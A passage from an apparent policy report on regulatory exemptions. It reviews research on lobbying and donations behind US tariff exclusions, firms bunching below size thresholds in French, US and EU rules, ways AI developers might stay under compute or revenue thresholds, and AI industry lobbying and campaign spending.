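The most surprising finding is the penalty for Democratic donations, but few firms gave only to Democrats. About three quarters of the requests from donor firms came from firms that had given to both parties, so the estimate depends largely on how firms split their money. Most firms that gave to both parties still gained slightly overall, because they tended to give more to Republicans.

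Donations also explain only a small part of who won. The researchers estimate that political spending of all kinds produced a net gain of about 94 approvals, out of a total of just over 1,000. USTR's stated criteria mattered more. Products on a published list of "Made in China 2025" goods almost never got an exclusion. The penalty for being on the list was clearly much larger than any effect of donations, but the estimate of 67.3 points can't be taken literally. Listed products made up 38.6% of the sample, so even if USTR had refused every one, the approval rate for everything else would have been only about 24%.

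Evidence on political geography is less consistent. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg found in *Section 301 and politics* that requests from a county with a Republican vote share 10 points higher were 10% more likely to be approved. Eldes and co-authors, whose study is described next, looked at nearly the same requests and found that firms in states that Donald Trump had won comfortably did somewhat worse than others. Both findings could be true, because a Republican county can be in a Democratic state, but together they give little reason to predict exemptions from a firm's location.

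### Lobbying and firm size

Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, used all 52,746 requests, including the majority filed by private companies. American lobbyists must file reports on the issues they work on. The researchers read thousands of these reports to find out which applicants had lobbied on the Section 301 tariffs. This is a better measure than total lobbying spending, much of which has nothing to do with tariffs.

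The paper reports that lobbying raised the chance of approval by "10% to 16%". These are percentage points, because its statistical model estimates the chance of approval directly, with coefficients from 0.10 to 0.16. Lobbying therefore raised the predicted chance from about 13% to between 20% and 30%. A relative gain of 10% would have raised it only to about 14%.

Almost all of this gain went to bigger firms. Among goods-producing companies, lobbying added 40 points for large firms and 45 for very large ones, but only about 4 for small firms, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Including service companies lowered the gain for very large firms to 30 points, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. That pattern supports the prediction that large firms win more of the relief they ask for. It also suggests a reason beyond the fixed cost of lobbying, because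 the small firms in this comparison had already paid that cost.

Very large firms with subsidiaries in China were a major exception. Lobbying gained them almost nothing, compared with about 50 points for very large firms without a Chinese subsidiary. When service companies are included, the gains were 11 and 30 points. Eldes and colleagues conclude that officials wanted to use a limited number of exclusions to protect American jobs and growth, so they favoured large firms that operated mostly at home. This fits the prediction that exemptions follow the economic aims of the people in office. USTR had published its concerns about China and economic harm before anyone applied, so officials did not invent these aims afterwards to justify their choices.

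Large firms may also have had an advantage because they can more easily afford well-connected lobbyists. Eldes and colleagues did not examine who the lobbyists were, but Fotak and colleagues found that firms did better if their lobbyists had worked in the Trump administration or went on to work there.

Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, grouped subsidiaries with their parent companies and found a smaller gain from lobbying of 5.0 points, or 3.4 with a different statistical method. Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied, 89 won no exemptions, and at least one of those had filed dozens of requests. Across the two studies, lobbying improved a firm's chances by roughly 3 to 16 points on average, but most requests from lobbying firms still failed.

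None of these estimates shows that lobbying caused the approvals. A firm with a strong case has more reason to pay for a lobbyist, and would have won more often even without one. *Exclusions for Sale?* (Xie 2025) describes a partial check by the economists Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li. They found that lobbying on trade was associated with approval only if it took place after the tariffs were announced, while lobbying on other issues showed no such change. The association therefore does not simply reflect an advantage for firms that are always politically active. However, the firms with the best cases may still have been the ones that started to lobby in 2018.

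### Objections from domestic producers

Before 2018, a firm that wanted relief from a tariff usually went to Congress. A member would introduce a bill to suspend the tariff on one product, such as a press for making large tyres, and a committee would decide whether to include it in a package with hundreds of other bills. The package had to pass by unanimous consent, so a single member could block it by objecting.

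Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free?*, studied more than 1,400 of these bills from 1999 to 2006. For every bill, a federal trade agency surveyed American companies that might make the product and recorded whether they objected, so the researchers could separate objections from the lobbying money behind them. When nobody objected, 90% of the bills succeeded. When a domestic firm objected but did not lobby, 26% succeeded, and when objectors also lobbied, 10% did. Lobbying by the firm that wanted the suspension made much less difference, with 75% of bills succeeding without it and 80% with it.

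These are raw rates, but objections still had an effect in a fuller analysis that controlled for lobbying on both sides. A second objector reduced the chances of an exemption further. In the Grossman-Helpman model, only contributions buy influence, so an objection without money should have had no effect. The finding strongly supports the prediction that an exemption is most likely to succeed when no organised group loses from it, and it suggests that the opponent does not need to be rich.

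Unanimous consent probably makes objections more powerful. Ludema and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of bargaining in Congress accounts for about a quarter of the difference in strength between an objection and lobbying by the applicant. They attribute the rest to the information in the objection. In the later exclusion process, where USTR decided alone, Eldes and colleagues found that public objections were associated with refusal on only two of the four lists. Somebody also has to ask for objections. The trade agency had a list of producers to survey, but no such list exists of the people an exempted AI developer might harm.

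### Favours or information?

Meco, a grill manufacturer in Tennessee, reported spending $40,000 on lobbying USTR and won several exclusions, even though its parts seemed to fall under "Made in China 2025". The exclusions might have been a favour, but the lobbying might also have given USTR useful information. The lobbyist may have explained the company's problem better than the form did, and the spending was evidence that Meco had a lot at stake, since a firm that stood to lose $10,000 would not pay $40,000 to avoid it.

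If lobbying mostly informs officials, the firms that win exemptions will tend to be those with the best reasons, and an exemption they lobbied for may be sensible. The same exemption deserves suspicion if officials are trading favours.

The best evidence for favours is that donating to Democrats hurt a firm's chances of an exemption. Such donations don't weaken the evidence in a firm's application, so the information account does not easily explain the effect. Some unmeasured difference between the firms could still be responsible. To reduce that risk, Fotak and colleagues compared firms that applied under the same product code and got different answers, and the pattern held. That comparison is good but imperfect, because some codes cover 20 or more distinct products.

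The evidence for information is broader:

- Xie reports that USTR took longer over requests from firms that had lobbied, used a professional representative or received a supportive letter. When it refused such requests, it was less likely to complain of missing evidence.
- Yan found more approvals where China supplied a larger share of imports, and fewer where buyers could easily switch to other products.
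- Swenson (2025), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade War Tariff Exemptions*, found that approvals were consistent with USTR's stated aim of refusing firms that had other places to buy.

Eldes and colleagues add that lobbying worked no better for firms that gave heavily to Republicans. This result and the donation study's can both be true. If donors had the same advantage whether or not they lobbied, it would show up in the donation study but not in a test of whether lobbying worked better for donors. Eldes and colleagues also doubt that firms were making deals with USTR, since most of the lobbying was aimed at Congress. But senators can pass requests along, and several did. Lindsey Graham intervened for multiple firms and Patty Murray for importers of empty coffee pods. Senators could have used this route to seek favours as easily as to pass on facts.

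Information and the stated criteria probably explain most of the outcomes, and favours explain a smaller part. The donation study covers only one administration, so a better test would be to run the same process under a Democratic president. If officials were rewarding supporters, the effects of the two kinds of donation should swap. Another test would be to hide applicants' names from a random half of the reviewers.

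A third test could examine how easily importers replaced products after their exclusions expired. USTR let 75% of the exclusions expire without an extension, so the tariff returned on those products. Importers should have struggled to replace the products whose applicants had lobbied if the lobbying had conveyed real information, but should have found other suppliers fairly easily if the applicants had won the exclusions through favours.

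### The steel and aluminium exemptions

Firms seeking relief from the March 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs applied to the Commerce Department, which ran its own process, overseen by an inspector general. Fotak and colleagues repeated their analysis on 14,671 of these requests and found no link between approval and either donations or lobbying. Objections and the availability of American substitutes, which the department was supposed to consider, did predict its decisions.

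The researchers attribute the difference to greater oversight and transparency, but the programmes differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that oversight was the reason. It does rule out the idea that this administration rewarded its donors wherever it could, because both programmes ran under the same president at the same time.

The Commerce Department approved about 89% of the requests in the sample. The roughly 1,600 refusals are probably enough to reveal a donor advantage of the size found at USTR, but a firm has little reason to seek a favour when nearly nine in ten applicants succeed without one. The steel exemptions also went to the individual applicant instead of to every importer of the product, and American steelmakers were well placed to object. USTR also published its requests and took comments on them, so the difference in transparency was smaller than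 it may seem.

Two programmes are too few to separate these explanations. Researchers would need to compare many programmes with different degrees of oversight, or study one in which oversight changed partway through. Some evidence supports the prediction that connections matter more where criteria are vague and decisions are hard to check, but it comes mostly from a single comparison.

### Do exemptions make the base rule stricter?

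Officials may set a different tariff if they expect to grant exemptions. The discussion so far has treated the tariff as a fixed burden that some firms escaped.

Suppose a product code covers two electric motors, one that American factories also make and one that only Chinese factories make. A tariff on the Chinese-only motor costs American buyers money and helps no American producer, so the government has a reason to keep the rate down if it must tax both motors equally. Exempting the Chinese-only motor lets it charge more on the other.

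Chor, Grant and Li built this idea into a model of trade between the United States, China and the rest of the world, and fitted it to the actual tariffs and exclusions. According to Xie, the average initial tariff was 21.5% with the exclusion process and would have been 20.7% without it. The welfare loss was $14.4 billion with the process, 21% more than the $11.9 billion without it, even though the exclusions exempted 15.8% of the targeted imports.

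In the model, a modest tariff benefits the country because Chinese sellers cut their prices to absorb part of it. The best rate on that basis is 9.9%, and each additional point above it does more harm than the last. The actual tariffs were already more than twice that high, so less than one extra point could do a lot of damage. The government in the model chose such high tariffs anyway because it also wanted to reduce Chinese profits, and exclusions gave it a more convenient way to pursue that goal.

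The timing fits the theory loosely. USTR raised the List 3 tariff from 10% to 25% in May 2019 and opened the exclusion process for that list in June. But officials created the original process in response to complaints about List 1, which suggests that it was not part of a plan.

Yan seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In this model, each firm knows how much an exclusion would help and can pay a fixed cost to send the government an imperfect signal about it. Lobbying reduced the average tariff from 24.3% to 20.7% and the welfare loss by about 18%. The government sets a lower tariff because a higher one would lead more firms to spend money on lobbying, which it counts as a cost. It also uses the signals to exempt the products where the tariff does the most harm.

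The results are compatible because they compare the real process with different alternatives.

| Research | What it compares | Average tariff | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chor, Grant and Li, as described by Xie | Exclusions, against no exclusions | 21.5%, against 20.7% | 21% larger |
| Yan | Exclusions with lobbying, against exclusions without lobbying | 20.7%, against 24.3% | About 18% smaller |

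An exclusion process could be a bad idea overall and still work better when firms can lobby officials about it. The 20.7% figure appears in both rows by coincidence. It is the tariff in a hypothetical world without exclusions in the first row and the actual tariff in the second. The models also make different assumptions, so one can't add their effects together.

Both sets of numbers come from simulations, since nobody observed the same trade war without exclusions or without lobbyists. Yan's simulation also assumes that lobbying can inform the government but can't change whose interests it favours, so it measures the benefit of information and leaves out any harm from favours. If the donation study is right that some approvals were rewards, the true benefit of lobbying is smaller than 18%, and perhaps negative.

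As in the tariff model, a legislature that can exempt small AI developers may be willing to demand more of large ones. In the model this is harmful, because the tariff is already too high for the country's good. But a safety duty may start out too weak, and then a stricter duty on fewer developers could leave the public safer, provided the exempt developers pose little of the risk.

### Exemptions without applications, 2025–2026

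In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of 10% to 50% on nearly every US trading partner, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. More than a thousand products were exempt from the start. ProPublica reported that month that firms had no formal way to apply for exemptions, and that executives and lobbyists were arguing for them in private.

PET resin, the plastic used in drinks bottles, was exempt even though it did not clearly belong to any of the categories that the White House had said it was sparing. Reyes Holdings, a large Coca-Cola bottler whose owners had given millions of dollars to Republican causes, had recently hired a lobbying firm with close ties to the White House to work on tariffs. But the head of the resin makers' trade association said he was as surprised as anyone, and asbestos, coral and cuttlebone were also exempt. A lobbyist told ProPublica that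 the explanation could be corruption but could "just as easily be incompetence".

The methods used on the Section 301 data can't settle a case like this, because they compare firms that won exemptions with firms that were refused, and without applications there is no list of firms that were refused. Researchers face the same problem with the thresholds in AI laws.

The exemptions grew quickly. American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions* (2026), from a centre-right think tank, estimates that they covered about 38% of US imports between April and December 2025, or 27% excluding goods such as steel that faced separate tariffs under Section 232, a national security law. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, and four days later the president replaced them with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act. The think tank estimates that 62% of imports were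 exempt from the new tariff, or 47% excluding Section 232 goods. Including products that qualify under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada raises the 62% to about 70%.

A 10% tariff that doesn't cover 62% of imports averages less than 4% across all imports. Gaps that large come close to hollowing out the tariff, at least when it was presented as applying to everyone. American Action Forum attributes a fall in the overall US tariff rate from about 14% to 10% to the wider exemptions, but some of that fall must have come from the lower basic rate, since many countries had previously faced much more than 10%.

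The exemptions only partly match the predictions. Those for electronics and semiconductors helped Apple, Nvidia and other very large companies, as one would expect if size and access matter. But the administration also exempted beef, coffee and other foods after shoppers complained about prices. Olson's theory would not predict a win for shoppers, who are a very large and unorganised group. Their votes and the visibility of grocery prices seem to have made up for their lack of a lobby, although food importers also benefited.

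Section 122 allows a tariff for at most 150 days unless Congress extends it, and the limit for this tariff fell on July 24, 2026. The Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminium, copper, lumber and trucks were still in force in April, though the administration had just lowered some of the metal tariffs and added exemptions. It was also investigating 86 countries under Section 301, the law behind the 2018 tariffs on China. Tariffs under that law could replace the Section 122 tariff and last longer. Section 301 does not require USTR to accept exclusion requests, so the administration can choose whether any new tariffs come with a public record of who asked for relief.

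## Natural experiments: how firms behave near thresholds

Firms had to apply for tariff exclusions, but a firm just above a size threshold can exempt itself by getting smaller or appearing to. Economists use this behaviour to estimate how much a regulatory obligation costs, and therefore how much an exemption is worth to the firms that might lobby for it.

### How bunching reveals a cost

*Bunching* is an unusual number of firms just below a regulatory threshold. Suppose a safety rule applies to every firm with yearly revenue of $100 million or more. Researchers would estimate its cost in four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

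1. Estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, using either the years before it began or a smooth curve fitted to firms far from the threshold. Say the answer is 20 firms in every $1 million band.
2. Count the real firms. There are 80 with revenue between $99 million and $100 million and none between $100 million and $103 million, so 60 firms have moved down.
3. Find the firm that moved furthest. It would have had revenue of $103 million, so it gave up $3 million in sales.
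4. Work out what that firm lost. If it would have made 10 cents of profit on each of those dollars, staying small costs it $300,000 a year. Slightly larger firms chose to comply, so the rule must cost about $300,000 too.

The result is the firm's private cost minus anything it gains from complying, such as cheaper loans for a company with better accounts. It leaves out the benefit to everyone else, so a rule with heavy bunching may still be worth having. The fourth step also assumes that firms gave up something real to get below the threshold.

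### French labour rules at 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing plan and follow stricter rules on mass dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied these duties with tax records covering about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size rises, but in the French records it is unusually high at 49 employees, drops sharply at 50 and stays lower than expected at all larger sizes.

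Garicano and colleagues estimated from this pattern that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained because the duties reduced larger firms' demand for workers, which held down wages at all firms.

But many of these firms were larger than they reported. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the headcounts that employers declared on tax forms with payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. The spike at 49 did not appear in the payroll records. About half of firms below the threshold under-declared their workforce, and the share jumped to around 70% at 50 workers. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, and firms with 51 tended to leave out two.

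Firms risked little by under-declaring their size, because the number on the tax form did not affect their taxes and so inspectors had little reason to check it. Trade unions could look up the declared figure, which made a lower number useful to firms. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when *declared* size passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much, given the fines and the 2,190 inspectors France employed. They also found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting could produce the same pattern, because dividing investment by too few workers overstates the ratio.

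The two teams also disagree about whether there is a shortage of larger firms, which matters more than the spike for the 2.3% estimate. Garicano and colleagues report similar results from payroll data, but *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the working paper behind the recount, finds no shortage in payroll data. The recount is more convincing because it applies the tax form's definition of headcount to the payroll records. If the recount is right, the spike mainly shows that some firms would rather put a false number on a form than take on the duties, which could be true even if the duties were a very small burden.

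### American disclosure and bank rules

American companies listed on a stock exchange face extra rules once their *public float*, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, passes certain levels. Since November 2004, for example, companies above $75 million have had to pay an outside auditor to check their internal controls. In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that companies bunch just below three such thresholds: $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They estimate that each set of rules costs companies near its threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. They put the cost of all the rules together at 4.3% of market value for the median public company, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% under other assumptions. These costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies, which business groups had blamed on regulation.

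In an earlier version of the paper, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) tested for bunching in years when each threshold was not in force and found none, which makes other explanations unlikely. They also found that firms stayed below the thresholds by rearranging their finances, without shrinking or lying. The firms paid out more to shareholders and borrowed to fill the gap, which lowered the value of their shares without changing their investment, assets or profits. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when the regulator measures public float, but not in the third.

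Banks have a similar incentive to stay below $10 billion in assets. Above that size, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required yearly stress tests, limited the fees banks charge shops for debit card payments and put banks under a consumer protection agency. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) compared the sizes of American banks before and after the law. Banks began to bunch below $10 billion and below $50 billion, where further rules started, but not at $20 billion or $40 billion, where the rules stayed the same.

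In work presented in 2021, Alvero and colleagues estimated that the largest bank to hold itself below $10 billion would otherwise have had $10.97 billion in assets. Giving up 9% of its assets cost it far less than 9% of its profit, because a bank's last loans earn little more than they cost. In their model, if R is the bank's natural size divided by the threshold, the share of profit lost is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, or about 0.41% when R = 1.0973. Because this was the largest bank that chose to stay below the threshold, that loss is also the estimated cost of the rules. Other estimates, some from surveys of the banks themselves, ranged from 0.9% to 9.9%.

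The model assumes that banks really gave up the missing assets, but nobody can confirm this from data on size alone. A bank could instead sell loans shortly before a reporting date and buy others afterwards. If banks used a cheaper method like that, the true cost of the rules could be even lower than 0.41%. Either way, legislators should be wary of compliance costs that firms report while asking for an exemption.

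### An exemption that was too wide

To judge whether an exemption goes further than its purpose requires, we need to know what the exempt firms would have done without it. Bunching cannot show this, but researchers had a chance to ask the question in Europe's carbon market.

The EU requires factories and power stations to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. At first it gave most permits away, and it planned to auction far more of them from 2013. Carbon-intensive industries objected that firms would move abroad and take their jobs and emissions with them. The EU agreed to keep giving permits to industries at risk of leaving, up to a benchmark based on the cleanest producers. An industry qualified in any of three ways:

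- permits would cost it more than 30% of the value it added
- its trade with countries outside the EU exceeded 30% of its market
- the two figures exceeded 5% and 10% respectively.

Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, calculated that only about 15% of the emissions in their sample of manufacturers came from industries that failed all three tests, though the share was 23% in another study. Most of the industries that qualified did so through trade, and many of those had permit costs below 5% of their value added.

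The researchers interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six countries. They asked whether carbon prices would force the firm to move production or close, and how the answer would change if it got free permits for 80% of its emissions. Without telling the managers, interviewers scored the answers from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete closure), with 3 meaning that the firm would move at least a tenth of its production or jobs. Firms in the carbon market averaged 2.1. Most firms said free permits would make no difference to their plans.

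A free permit does some good only if it goes to a firm that would leave without it and stay with it. Under the EU's rules, firms got free permits for 52.3% of emissions. Martin and colleagues estimate that giving the right firms permits for 13% of emissions would have held the risk of emissions moving abroad at the same level. For the risk to jobs, 1.6% would have been enough. Allowing for sampling error raises these figures to at most 22.3% and 7.0%. In a working paper, Martin and colleagues (2012) estimate the overpayment at €6.7 billion a year.

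These figures depend on managers' predictions and on the probability the researchers assigned to each score, such as 10% for a 3 and 99% for a 5. Some independent support comes from employment, which increased slightly when energy prices at home rose relative to prices abroad, but by less in the industries with higher scores.

Exempting whole industries caused much of the waste. Giving the same number of free permits to the best choice of individual firms would have cut the share of emissions at risk from 22.8% to 13.2%, while the best choice of industries would have cut it only to 21.9%. AI exemptions also cover whole classes of firms, so they may well include many developers that would have complied without much trouble.

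The carbon exemption did less harm than its breadth suggests. Exempt firms still had to hand in a permit for each tonne they emitted, so the exemption cost governments money but did not change the cap on total emissions. An AI developer below a threshold, by contrast, is exempt from the safety duty itself, so an equally broad exemption would leave people less protected unless the exempt developers posed little risk.

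### Staying below 10^26 FLOP

The most obvious way to stay below a compute threshold is to train a smaller model. Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the earlier price of about $140 million per 10^26, the run costs $168 million. Assume the last dollar spent on computation brings in one dollar, and each extra 1% of computation is worth the same amount. Cutting the run to just under 10^26 then saves $28 million but loses $30.6 million in income, a net loss of $2.6 million. If complying costs $3 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, the developer does slightly better by cutting the run. A developer planning 1.5 × 10^26 would lose about $15 million by cutting to the same level, so it would comply.

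On these assumptions, developers might shrink only models planned within about 20% of the threshold, and only for a short time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that didn't increase its training computation for a year would end up using a quarter as much as a rival that kept pace. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have even less reason to stay below the threshold, since crossing 10^26 subjects them only to California's lighter duties.

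Misreporting computation would be easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* looked at the EU's rules, a revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary testing, and found that none included an independent technical way to check the computation that developers report. The French tax form had the same weakness. Lying would be riskier for a frontier developer, because dozens of employees may know how large a training run was, and California protects those who report a serious danger. But a developer near the threshold may not need to lie, because its total could depend on whether it counts an abandoned run, or the computation another model used to write its training data.

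Other methods get more capability out of the same training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four: extensive fine-tuning, reusing existing models (for example by distillation), expanding a smaller model, and using more computation when the model runs. Their costs differ a lot:

- Fine-tuning another firm's open-weight model costs very little compared with a $140 million training run. California's definition does not seem to cover a firm that does only this. But the firm has to wait for someone else to release a good model, and rivals can use the same one.
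- Distilling one's own large model achieves little, because a developer that used more than 10^26 FLOP on the large model is already a frontier developer. Distilling a competitor's model could avoid the threshold, at the risk of a legal dispute or of losing access.
- Running a model for longer moves the cost from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The thresholds it reviews do not count that later computation. This suits a developer with a few valuable tasks better than one that answers billions of cheap questions.

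Developers already use all these methods to save money, so a threshold only adds to an existing incentive. This makes avoidance hard to recognise, since a developer that distils a model to save $100 million also escapes the duties without trying to. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, which is a partial defence against avoidance because a developer just under the line can't be sure of escaping the duties.

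### Staying below $500 million

Few developers would turn away customers to stay below the revenue threshold. If a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales and compliance costs $3 million, it would gain by limiting sales only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $515 million. A fast-growing company could pass through that range in a week or two.

The timing of revenue is easier to adjust. A developer heading for $510 million in annual revenue could move a $20 million contract from December to January and stay in the lighter class for another year. It would lose little beyond a short delay in payment, but it would start the new year $20 million closer to the threshold.

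A developer could not get below a revenue threshold by splitting itself up, because affiliates' revenue counts too, but selling through an outside partner might work. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $700 million for access to a model, and the cloud company keeps 30%. Depending on the contract and the accounting rules, the developer might record $700 million in revenue or only $490 million. If it recorded the lower figure, its official size would be smaller but its business would be the same, as with the companies that swapped shares for debt.

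### Too few developers for a statistical test

Researchers can see a small bump in data on about 200,000 French manufacturers or in 40,000 quarterly bank records. Frontier AI provides far fewer observations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and just two above 10^26. It forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

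Even that would probably be too few. Suppose 20 models used between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About three would fall within 10% of the threshold. If researchers found six there, twice as many as expected, they could not rule out luck, because chance alone would put six or more there about one time in twelve.

The data have other problems. Training runs grow so quickly that earlier years are a poor guide to what developers would have done without a law. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and an outside estimate that is wrong by 30% can put a model on the wrong side of the line. Several models may come from one company and reflect a single decision. A test at the $500 million revenue threshold would be weaker still, because few frontier developers are likely to have revenue near that amount.

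There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model or its revenue below an AI threshold to escape a duty. The DeepSeek models that fell below 10^26 operations are not an example, because efficient methods or a shortage of chips could explain their lower training compute equally well. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers don't do this, because most of the duties are new or not yet in force and successful avoidance would leave little public trace.

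Better evidence would have to come from individual companies. An internal plan in which a developer cut a training run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and gave the law as its reason would be stronger evidence than any count of models. Regulators could also compare a developer's declared computation with its chip-hours and cloud bills, much as Askenazy and colleagues compared tax forms with payrolls.

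## Lobbying data: who asks for what in AI policy

A developer can ask lawmakers to move a threshold instead of shrinking a model to fit under it. Evidence of these requests appears in lobbying reports, meeting logs, comments to agencies and campaign accounts. Most of these records show who spent money or met an official, but not what they asked for.

### Federal lobbying reports

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, which parts of government they contacted and who did the lobbying. They do not have to report whether they supported or opposed a bill.

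POGO, a government watchdog, reports in its investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending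 and OpenAI nearly doubled it. Issue One, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on money in politics, counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations (*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026).

None of these figures measures lobbying on AI safety rules. Meta also lobbies on privacy and children's safety, so its total is too high to use as a measure of its AI safety lobbying. The federal totals also leave out lobbying of state governments, even though state legislators wrote all three American frontier AI laws.

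Even the ranking of companies by lobbying spending is uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two laboratories spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But POGO's figures imply that the three companies together spent about $6.1 million that quarter, which would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia. Anthropic could have exceeded that only if OpenAI had spent less than about $0.3 million. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

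### Meetings in Brussels

In the European Union, lobbyists declare their budgets in a transparency register, and senior officials publish lists of their meetings. *Byte by byte*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used these records to study the final year of negotiations over the AI Act. The group compares Big Tech with the tobacco industry and thinks lawmakers should learn from how they shut tobacco companies out.

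Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, by one count. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, or 87%. Civil society groups had twelve and academics had one. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October of that year, 185 of them (67%) with industry.

The 87% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because companies will lobby on a law that regulates them and nobody knows what share of meetings would be fair. The Parliament's figures are more useful because they include an earlier period, 2019 to 2022, when industry had 56% of the meetings. Industry's share rose as the Parliament began to consider duties for general-purpose models. The busiest month was March 2023, when the two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

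Meeting counts also put all companies in a single industry category, even when one company wants a higher threshold and its rival wants the threshold abolished.

### Comments to federal agencies

Before a US agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information. Commenters often say exactly what they want, so comments resemble tariff applications more than lobbying reports do.

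*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against about 100 hand-labelled comments.

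The researchers found little sign of *information capture*, in which an industry gains control of regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so firms may leave the legal argument to them.

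Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own material. These 38 were not mainly companies, and 13 of them were civil society organisations.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether industry got what it wanted, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation. Companies that regularly meet officials may also feel less need to cite sources in their comments. The American frontier laws did not go through this comment process, because state legislatures passed them as statutes.

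### Interviews with experts

Some influence on policy leaves no written record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies affect American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Fewer mentioned funding of academic research or control of information.

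The interviews predate all three American frontier laws, and 17 people's impressions can't show how often a tactic works. But the interviews do suggest a problem with using lobbying records to explain exemptions. If companies and researchers had already persuaded legislators that only very large models are dangerous, those legislators could set a compute threshold without anyone asking for one.

### Rival committees in the 2026 midterms

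AI companies and their investors have put far more money into elections than into federal lobbying. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election rules, estimates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. Some of it went to *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

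Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival super PAC network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Both networks support candidates from both parties.

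A tracker run by the writer Molly White put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) used another tracker, which recorded $72.3 million by November 6. Committees that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and Public First and other committees that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. These totals for candidate spending contradict what the head of an advocacy group told POGO in October, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

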